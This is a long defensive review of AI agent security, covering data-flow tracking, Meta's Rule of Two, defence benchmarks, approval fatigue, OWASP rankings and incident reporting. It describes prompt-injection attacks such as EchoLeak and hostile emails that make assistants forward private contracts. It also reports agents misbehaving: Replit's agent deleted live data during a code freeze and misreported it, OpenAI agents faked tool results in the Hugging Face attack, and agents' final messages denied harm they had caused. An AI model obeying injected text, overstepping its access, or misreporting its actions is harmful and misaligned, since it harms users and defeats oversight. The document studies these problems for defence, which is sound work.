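Kolluri and colleagues' design, like the earlier ones it builds on, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted, and its guarantee depends on this. A mail tool like postmark-mcp, which secretly copied every message to its author, would therefore pass the check. Tracking would also do little to prevent an accident like the one at DataTalks.Club, where the owner himself agreed to the deletion.

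CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the agent reads, so the assistant can't carry out a request like "do what Amy's email asks". A related design, FIDES, lets the planning model read untrusted text, but then treats all its later decisions as untrusted. In Prudentia, designed by Kolluri and colleagues, the user can also declare a particular email trustworthy. If the email lists ten tasks, the user approves it once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks a hostile line in the email gives that line the same authority as the rest.

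Labels also tend to spread. Nobody can yet tell which part of a model's input influenced which part of its output, so the output has to inherit every restriction on the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that everything may eventually carry every label, which defeats their purpose. Even a harmless summary of an untrusted email counts as untrusted in *SPA* (2026), a later design for agents that work across several requests. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same kind of tracking to an agent's command line.

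Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about anything that requires users to think about security policies. He wrote that he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field.

Reports conflict on how much designs like CaMeL reduce task completion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, while completing about as many tasks as other agents. Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, report that such designs can reduce task completion by up to 30%.

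But they argue that this comparison is unfair to tracking, because it requires the protected agent to work entirely alone while crediting the unprotected agent for actions that a real product would ask a person to approve. When they counted those approvals, basic tracking reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. These figures measure how often the agent interrupts someone, and assume that the person approves whatever the task needs. They don't measure whether the person would notice an attack.

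### A simpler rule

Few developers could build an interpreter like CaMeL's, but most could apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

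Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties should act only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration, but the third property in Meta's rule is broader. It includes making changes as well as communicating, so the rule also covers a hostile message that gets an assistant to delete mail.

Forwarding the contract involves all three properties. The developer can try removing each one.

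| Removed | What the assistant may do | Result for the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail from trusted senders only | Works if Amy counts as trusted, but fails to protect the user if someone has taken over her account |
| B | Work without private data | Impossible, since the contract is private |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft | Works once the user approves the lawyer's address |

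Removing C means the user is asked the same question as under CaMeL's check. The two differ when the user types the lawyer's address in a session where the assistant also reads Amy's email. The Rule of Two still requires approval, unless the lawyer is already a trusted recipient, because the session has all three properties. CaMeL would send the contract without asking because the email did not influence the address. The Rule of Two is simpler but therefore interrupts the user more often.

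Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through. For example, it could do research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is much weaker against accidents. One of Meta's examples of a compliant agent is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only data from vetted authors. Claude Code at DataTalks.Club similarly seems to have had access to live systems and read no text from strangers, so the rule would not have required supervision. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

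### The defences compared

Wang and colleagues tested defences, most of them taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes, on 62 of their rebuilt incidents. They grouped allowlists, blocklists, limited credentials and spending caps as tool-layer checks. The table gives the number of sessions in which harm still occurred.

| Model | Tool-layer checks | Confirmation | Data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
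| GPT-5.6-luna | 3 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 of 154 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

All three kinds of defence worked well, and the differences in harm between models nearly disappeared. Behind tool-layer checks, Gemini and DeepSeek, which follow injected instructions fairly readily, caused no more harm than Claude Sonnet 4.6. One would expect this, because the checks don't depend on the model's judgment.

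The zeros aren't conclusive, because a true harm rate of about 10% could still produce no harm in 27 sessions by chance. The researchers also tested different kinds of defence on different incidents, so the table doesn't prove that confirmation is safer than a spending cap in the same situation.

Adaptive attacks showed clearer differences between the defences. Tool-layer checks that recognised only the form of an action became considerably weaker, because attackers could cause the same harm through another form. Data-flow tracking held up better, with harm in only a few sessions, all with Gemini or DeepSeek. Confirmation faced no adaptive attacks, so its perfect result comes from an easier test.

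GPT-5.6-luna also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). Wang and colleagues think the agent probably stopped to wait for an answer, or that the user declined a step the task needed. The other four models showed no such drop.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40% | 26% |
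| GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 81% |

Asking for permission is unlikely to make an agent more capable, so the higher percentages probably reflect easier tasks in the sessions with confirmation. The same problem affects GPT-5.6-luna's results for the other defences. It completed 18 of 27 tasks with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 with tool-layer checks, both higher rates than with no defence. The defences seem to leave most agents able to work, but these figures can't show exactly how much any one defence reduces task completion.

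The biggest reservation about confirmation is that a program played the user instead of a person, and it approved only actions that the task had asked for.

### Do people read what they approve?

Real users are much less careful than the simulated one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be reasonable because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they are paying attention.

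Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, a drop that large is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

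People who don't work in software do somewhat better when the requests are in plain language, but still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. They were fairly selective, approving a call to the airport 88% of the time and a public post about the user's trip 21% of the time.

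Another group saw requests only for actions that a model flagged as needing a decision. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them, so detection alone was not enough to stop them.

Yan expected that people might do better if they set rules before the requests started. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask", which only postpones a decision, for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who decided on everything. The size of the gap is uncertain because the simulation involved no real money or messages and Yan assigned some of the third group without randomisation.

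User approval can fail to prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from real use about agents and users' files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a short command to run a script also approves everything inside the script.

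Some of this is a design problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that products stop treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Data-flow tracking could also help, because it reduces the number of questions and can provide a specific reason for each one that the user can check, such as "This address came from an email, not from you."

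### What shipped products adopted

By late 2026, the main vendors combined fixed limits with models that check other models. None of the vendor documents discussed here describes tracking every piece of data as CaMeL does.

| Product | Limits enforced by ordinary code | Judgments left to a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Restricted web addresses, no direct access to stored passwords, confirmation before visiting listed sensitive sites | Which sites are relevant, and whether an action fits the task |
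| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | No live web pages, agent mode or file downloads | Which connected apps a company's administrator permits |
| Claude Code | Permission rules and an optional sandbox | Whether an action is too risky to run |

Google's Chrome browser comes closest to CaMeL. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that vets each action the agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but no web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The design also separates websites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. A hijacked agent could then pass data only to sites in the second group. The first released version kept only one list, of sites where the agent could read, click and type.

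A model still decides which sites belong on the list, so the boundary depends on the model deciding correctly. Some of Chrome's other protections are firmer. The agent can open only known, public web addresses, which makes it harder to hide private data inside an address, as EchoLeak did with Copilot. It also has to ask the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before payments and messages, but this protection is weaker because Chrome first has to recognise the action.

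OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data that limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode. ChatGPT may also stop displaying images in its answers, which would close the route that EchoLeak used. The setting doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading hostile text, so an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. It protects data mainly by removing many of the abilities that make an agent useful, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex. For people who keep those abilities, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced labels that warn users about certain features but don't block anything.

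Anthropic instead reduced the number of questions. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode's classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In a separate test, after Anthropic had strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

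Auto mode therefore reviews actions better than most of the testers did, but its protection still depends on a model's decision. A separate credential without permission to delete a database blocks the deletion even when the classifier is wrong.

Lockdown Mode would probably block the forwarded contract on a personal account, Chrome's agent would try to pause before sending it, and auto mode would usually leave the decision to its classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People are more likely to review well if they are rarely asked to, since Anthropic's testers did worst after dozens of routine prompts.

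## Do the field's shared lists of threats match the harm?

Few companies can study hundreds of incidents before giving an agent access to their email, so many start from someone else's list of threats. The best-known are the "Top 10" lists of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. All three editions of its list for language-model applications rank prompt injection first. Yet prompt injection accounts for only 2 of the 72 cases of real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected.

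A useful list can include dangers that have not yet hurt many people, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. But it matters to a developer who has time to fix only one or two problems.

### How incidents enter the lists

OWASP (2026) offers its list to developers, architects and security teams as a guide to the most critical risks, with attack scenarios and recommended controls. Until 2026, the ranking was based only on practitioners' judgment. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP first tested that judgment against incident data in its August 2026 edition. It gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, and automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail.

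The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the result:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Suppose, for simplicity, that both parts of the score run from 0 to 1. A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the most incidents could outscore it only if its own vote were above two-thirds of the maximum. OWASP chose these weights so that one unusual year of data could not override the practitioners' votes, but the weights also allow a risk to stay at the top with very little recorded harm.

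The incident data is also an imperfect measure of the harm agents cause, because vulnerability databases list weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them, and OWASP's list covers chatbots as well as agents. Misinformation is one of the most common problems in OWASP's data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, but Wang and colleagues attribute only 6 of their 199 agent cases to false statements that someone relied on.

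OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 and says more than 100 experts helped develop it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a public case for six of the ten entries, and four of those cases are familiar.

| Entry | Case named | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | No known victims |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | None found, since the planted command failed |
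| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The attack on agents connected to GitHub | None known; researchers demonstrated it |
| Rogue agents | Replit | The agent deleted live data, which the user later recovered |

Only the Replit case among these examples involved a known loss, so Sotiropoulos and colleagues overstate what the examples show when they call the risks on the list "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters".

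The heading a case is listed under also matters, because readers will look there for a remedy. The GitHub attack is listed under supply chain, although the hostile text was in a bug report and the attacker did not need to tamper with any tool. Amazon Q is listed under tool misuse, although the attacker got in through the supply chain. Replit's deletion is listed under rogue agents, a heading for misalignment and concealment. Replit's agent did misreport what it had done, but separating the databases protected live data. A developer who looked only for signs of a rogue agent might never check whether the databases were shared.

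MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS gives analysts common names for the steps of an attack. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* labels each of its more than 7,000 entries with categories from ATLAS and both OWASP lists. But because ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods, it has no obvious place for an accident like the deletion at DataTalks.Club.

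### From a case to a control

The agentic list includes EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack, in which hostile content changes an agent's goal. The closest entry in the list for language-model applications is prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice for that entry is to assume a model will eventually follow hostile instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

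Copilot already limited where its answers could load images from, but EchoLeak got past that limit through approved sites. So the advice covers the right part of the system, but a developer still has to find every way data can leave and test whether the limit works.

The link between case and control is more detailed for excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* cites a report by the security company PromptArmor about data theft from private channels through Slack AI, an assistant in a workplace chat service. It then works through an example much like the email assistant, in which a user wants summaries of incoming mail, but the add-on the developer chose can also send messages. A hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

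OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes and gives a control for each.

| Cause | In the mailbox example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The add-on can send mail as well as read it | Use an add-on that only reads mail |
| Excessive permissions | The assistant's sign-in gives it more than read access | Use a sign-in that allows only reading |
| Excessive autonomy | The assistant sends mail without asking | Have the user review each draft and press "send" |

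The first two controls would stop the forwarding even if the model followed the hostile email's instructions. They suit an assistant that only summarises mail, but one that has to answer Amy needs to be able to send replies. The third control allows replies but relies on a person paying attention, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. None of the three would necessarily stop a leak like EchoLeak. OWASP also suggests limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given time, which would reduce the damage but not prevent the theft.

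### What moved between 2025 and 2026

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order.

| Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour against the developer's wishes | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone not entitled to it | 2 | 2 |
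| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model or component from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data behind a model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Someone relies on a false answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Hidden instructions or other context leak | 7 | 8 |
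| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system that finds documents for the model is unsafe | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

The rise of excessive agency brings the list closer to the recorded harm. OWASP's definition applies regardless of why the model went wrong, so it covers both Replit's deletion and a theft through a hostile email. In OWASP's announcement of the new edition (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection for agents, but the catalogue by Wang and colleagues supports his point. Its two most common causes of real harm were actions on the wrong target and drastic steps taken without any check. Tighter permissions could have limited the damage in many of these cases.

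A risk can drop in rank without going away. Improper output handling fell to last place, although it now covers software that automatically fetches links, as happened in EchoLeak. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the category dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the new third place. He argues that agents need enough power to find and repair their own security gaps, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". He is right that nobody can approve every action in advance when an agent behaves slightly differently each time. But denying an agent's sign-in permission to delete a database protects the database without anyone having to predict how the agent might try to delete it. Self-repair would also do little against a theft, because an agent can't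 recall an email it has sent.

### Government guidance starts with privilege

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), sorts the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It first discusses what an agent's access allows it to do, and treats prompt injection mainly as a weakness that agents inherit from language models.

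In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. In another scenario, which needs no technical attack, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

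The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. This would rule out much of what companies already do with agents, including an assistant that can read contracts and password resets. For those who go further, the guidance recommends controls that fit several of the public cases:

- The system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. A rule of this kind might have stopped Kiro from deleting an environment at Amazon.
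- The agent has no write access to its logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked tool results in their transcripts.
- Access to powerful functions expires as soon as the task is finished, so an agent can't use an old permission for something else.

The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, for which the evidence is much weaker. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish their tasks because their decryption keys had gone to other agents. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for their keys. None posted when the file listed a read-only service instead. A larger run added a rule against messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. That run also included a sentence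 about scoring that was missing from the original reports, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. The rule still didn't stop most of these agents, and removing the board from the sandbox would have been more reliable.

The agencies recommend OWASP's material and ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's agentic list, which the guidance includes in its further reading, covers some of those attacks.

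### Why is there so little recorded harm from injection?

OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not have made its top ten if it had ranked risks by incidents alone. It argues that the public count of incidents understates the risk because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

Good defences could plausibly explain why large providers have had few incidents. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have invested in defences, and their newer models resist injected instructions much better than older ones. But this explanation is difficult to test, because few incidents could also mean that hardly anyone attacks. It also fits less well for companies with weak defences. If criminals were attacking widely, we would expect more known victims among those companies, although some would not notice a theft and others would not report it.

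The alternative explanation is that attackers prefer easier methods such as phishing, as studies that Pustozerova and colleagues cite have found. Malicious OpenClaw skills support this, since most delivered ordinary malware even though the criminals had chosen to target an agent's users.

This preference may not last. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, when few assistants held much worth stealing, and they concern attacks carefully tuned to a particular model. A hostile email in plain English can cost as little as a phishing message, and it doesn't need to fool a person. Criminals could change their methods quickly if they found a text that worked against a widely used assistant.

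Both explanations are probably partly true, and they lead to different forecasts. If defences keep the count low, relaxing them would soon produce victims. If criminals simply have easier options, the count could rise even if defences stay the same, for example if companies get better at stopping phishing. In either case, a low count so far is a poor reason to leave an agent with private data unprotected.

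### Attempts are not successes

Counts of attempted attacks can help separate the explanations because they include attacks that failed. Google found a 32% rise in injection attempts on the live web between November 2025 and February 2026. This is evidence that some people outside research are interested in such attacks, but it doesn't show that thefts rose by a third.

A hostile text on a web page has to pass several stages before it does harm:

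successes = attempts × share that an agent reads × share that the agent follows × share where the agent's access makes harm possible

Attempts can therefore rise while successes fall. On Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded nearly two-thirds less often against Claude Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8. If real attacks followed the same pattern and every user switched to the newer model, 32% more attempts would still produce about half as many successes. In practice, many people use older or weaker models, and attackers also improve their texts.

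Some attempts are marketing rather than theft. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting prompts wanted assistants to recommend their products. A count that combines such marketing with attempts to steal passwords would be a poor measure of the danger to an email account. To judge that danger, defenders need to know what instructions the text contained and what the agent then did.

Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. Tests of newer models mostly show better resistance, though attackers may be keeping their best methods private. Limiting an agent's access, as Wilson advises, helps in either case.

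### What the benchmarks leave out

Priorities also influence what researchers test. Benchmarks are useful for comparing defences because they run many models on the same tasks, but Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who build agent security benchmarks design the test cases themselves instead of taking them from reported incidents. AgentDojo, for example, runs its tasks with and without an injected instruction. An agent could do very well on such a test and still wipe a live database if nobody had told it the database was live.

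A defence that looks for injected instructions cannot detect such an accident, because it involves none. The rebuilt incidents show how much harm such a defence can miss.

| Model | Prompt injection (43 rebuilds) | No attacker (48 rebuilds) | Any attacker (60 rebuilds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 31% | 32% |
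| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 29% | 37% |

*Share of sessions with harm when the hazard was present.*

All five models caused more harm in the rebuilds without an attacker than in those with prompt injection, although the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is negligible. The last column also includes hostile tools and other attacks, and there three of the five models did worse with an attacker than without one. The results support adding accidents to benchmarks, but they don't show that attacks matter less.

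The injection rates may also be too low, because some of the rebuilds copied famous exploits. The agencies behind the joint guidance complain more broadly that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. This applies equally to tests of accidents and attacks.

### Should injection still come first?

Pustozerova and colleagues accept that attacks on agents are rare but argue for early defences, because the damage could be high and an agent's autonomy could increase it. A simple calculation shows why frequency alone can't settle the order:

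expected loss = chance of the event × cost if it happens

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting a folder that would cost $10,000 to rebuild, and a 0.01% chance of leaking a file whose disclosure would cost $5 million. The deletion is a hundred times more likely, but its expected loss is $100 a year, compared with $500 for the leak. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for real agents. The order would reverse if the leak cost less than $1 million or the deletion cost more than $50,000.

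There are two better reasons to take injection seriously before victims appear. One is that a company can often undo a deletion, as the users of Replit and DataTalks.Club eventually did, but it can't take back a contract leaked through injection. The other is that an attacker who found a reusable text for a popular assistant could send it to thousands of people before the provider reacted. Accidents can also repeat across many users, but nobody spreads them deliberately.

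These are good arguments for research into injection and for testing any agent that reads strangers' text and holds private data, but not every developer should start with injection. A coding agent that works only on its owner's files may seldom read hostile text, yet it can delete those files from the first day it is used. Its developer should tighten its permissions and set up an independent backup before adding an injection filter.

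Limiting the email assistant's access comes first under either ranking, so the order matters less for its developer, who can then test the assistant against both dangers. Wang and colleagues have released their rebuilt incidents as a benchmark, and estimate that running it on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

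## How are incidents reported, and what do the reports leave out?

Wang and colleagues could reconstruct incidents only from public information, and many reports leave out the events just before the harm. People report agent failures through several channels, most of which were designed for other purposes, such as tracking flaws in ordinary software. Some laws now require companies to report the most serious incidents, but the threshold is so high that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may not have met it.

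### Who hears about a failure

Someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, and both publish after the vendor has fixed it. For EchoLeak this took five months, and the public CVE record appeared only at the end. Accidents have no equivalent reporting process. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database, no researcher had a finding to submit, and the news got out because the customer, Jason Lemkin, was posting about his project as it went wrong.

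| Channel | What it captures | Who can see it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure to a vendor | A flaw and how to reproduce it | The finder and the vendor | The vendor |
| CVE record | One flaw, with its severity and dates | Anyone | Often the vendor itself |
| Company postmortem | What happened and what the company repaired | Anyone | The company, unless it invites outsiders |
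| AI Incident Database | Harm from any AI, mostly from press reports | Anyone | The database's editors |
| OECD monitor | News of harm or danger from any AI | Anyone | Language models sort the stories, but the OECD doesn't verify them |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Incidents that organisations submit | Participating organisations, in anonymised form | MITRE |
| News reports | Whatever a victim, a company or a document reveals | Anyone | The news outlet |

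A CVE record requires a flaw in a product, and giving an agent too much access to its owner's files may not count as one. CVE records therefore contain a great deal about prompt injection and very little about deleted databases, although deletions have caused more of the known harm.

Postmortems cover both kinds of failure, but each company decides what to include in its own. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published one about the July attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page postmortem is almost all text. It omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents and some of the agents' messages, which OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. The outside investigators published a separate 91-page report,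 but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

### Seventeen fields, filled in for Replit

Existing AI incident forms mostly suit systems that take one input and give one output, not agents that take dozens of steps. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and companies what a report about a compromised agent should contain, and arrived at 17 fields. Together, these fields describe the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of what it read, reasoned and did before the harm.

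For autonomy, tools and the arrangement of agents, the form records what the design allowed separately from what happened. Suppose an agent wrote code that exposed private data. If a person approved the code before it ran, the company may need to improve its reviews, but if the user had authorised the agent to act continuously, nobody had a chance to review the code.

The form also covers memory and delegation. An agent's stored notes can change after an incident, so its operator has to save a tamper-evident copy of the version the agent read. Delegation is the chain of people and agents who passed the task along. An agent may act with its user's permissions or under its own account. An investigator who doesn't know which can't tell whether the agent got around its limits or had been given too much access.

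The experts were asked about attacks, but Pustozerova and colleagues think the same way of describing the agent could work for other incidents. Here is the agent in the Replit deletion described that way, based on what Lemkin, his company, Replit's chief executive and the press made public.

| Field | What public accounts give |
|---|---|
| Messages between user and agent | Excerpts, but not the full exchange |
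| Reasoning text | Blank |
| Origin and version of outside data | Blank |
| Data read and changed | The loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, but no full list of reads and changes |
| Autonomy allowed by design | The agent could change live data without approval; other limits are unclear |
| Autonomy exercised | The agent deleted the data without asking, during a code freeze |
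| Trust boundaries | None between development and the live site, which shared a database |
| Available tools | Database commands, but no full list or versions |
| Tools used, with inputs and responses | Destructive commands, reportedly after queries came back empty, but no complete log |
| Actions on the operating system | Blank |
| The agent's identity | It had production credentials, but it is unclear under whose account |
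| Chain of delegation | Lemkin instructed the agent, but his exact prompts are not public |
| Authentication tokens | Blank |
| Agents in the design | Blank |
| Agents that took part | Blank |
| Coordination protocols | Blank |
| Messages between agents | Blank |

Two fields are full, seven are partly filled and eight are blank. The last four may be blank because only one agent was involved, or because nobody mentioned any other agents. A usable form would need separate answers for "none" and "not known".

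Replit needed only one of the two completed fields to make its most important repair. Once it knew that development and the live site shared a database, it could separate them without reconstructing the agent's reasoning. The missing fields matter more for deciding whether the model was at fault. The agent may have misread the empty query results, or it may have recognised live data and gone ahead anyway. Its reasoning and the tools' responses might show which happened, and Replit is most likely to have them.

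None of the 17 fields is specifically for the model's name and version, which Wang and colleagues list first among the details that reports seldom include. Pustozerova and colleagues intend their fields to supplement existing forms, which may already cover the model. They call the scheme preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory, because a long form could become a burden and cause problems of its own.

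### Where reports go wrong

Checking an incident report against a better source often changes it. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, though the AI agents that compiled the records may have introduced some of the errors. Of the 199 cases they kept, 29 are supported only by news stories.

Missing details are harder to correct than wrong ones. The five main models failed to reproduce the harm in 51 of the rebuilt incidents. In 11 of these, the rebuild lacked a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the product displays images in the agent's replies. After the researchers added the missing details, at least one model reproduced the harm in 8 of the 11, including the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agents. A company that tested its own agent using only the original reports could have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

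Reports also seldom include the developer's instructions to the model, the earlier conversation, or the tool output that came just before the harmful action. Without these, a reader can learn that an agent deleted a database but not what led it to do so.

An agent's own account of an incident is often unreliable. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them (57%). GPT-5.6-luna's final message did so in 18 of 49 harmful sessions (37%). The models may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since an agent that never recognised the hazard may not know that it did damage, but the message misleads the user either way. Whoever writes the report should check for damage directly.

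### Why a log may not show where an attack got in

Many agent applications log the agent's plans, searches and tool calls. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) shows that such a log can reveal little about an attack's origin. In its example, a user asks GPT-Researcher, a program that researches questions and writes up the answers, whether Nvidia's share price is going up. The resulting report contains false information, although the program's other reports are correct.

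The analyst has to consider three possible causes: the model made something up, someone tampered with a web page, or someone planted a false document in the user's own collection. The log lists the research plan, the pages visited and the requests to the model, which is enough to rule out the first two causes. But it doesn't record which part of the program loaded the planted document, and the collection may contain hundreds of files.

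The analyst then turns to the program's source code, which contains 1,895 function calls that could bring in untrusted content. Comparing the code with the log narrows these to 1,518. Checking those by hand would take hours, because the analyst can seldom tell from a line that loads a file which of the agent's activities it belongs to.

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this search. It groups the program's code by the kind of source it deals with, such as the web or stored documents, so the analyst can ask directly for the code that reads stored documents. They tested it on eight attacks against five applications, and in all eight it narrowed the search to the one correct function call. The analyst had 64% to 94% less to inspect than with an ordinary trace of how data moves through the program.

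Origin finds the line of code where the attack entered, which isn't always enough to identify the hostile document. If the program logged what that line loaded, the analyst can tell the user which file to delete. Otherwise, the analyst can only recommend what the developers should log in future.

The tests also cover only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues leave out agents like OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step as it goes. Coding and browser agents also work this way, so the results may not apply to many of the agents involved in public incidents.

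An attack that works through memory is even harder to trace, because the harm may come much later. EU rules on high-risk AI systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may run out before anyone notices a slow attack, and that the rules don't specifically require logs to cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

### What the law requires

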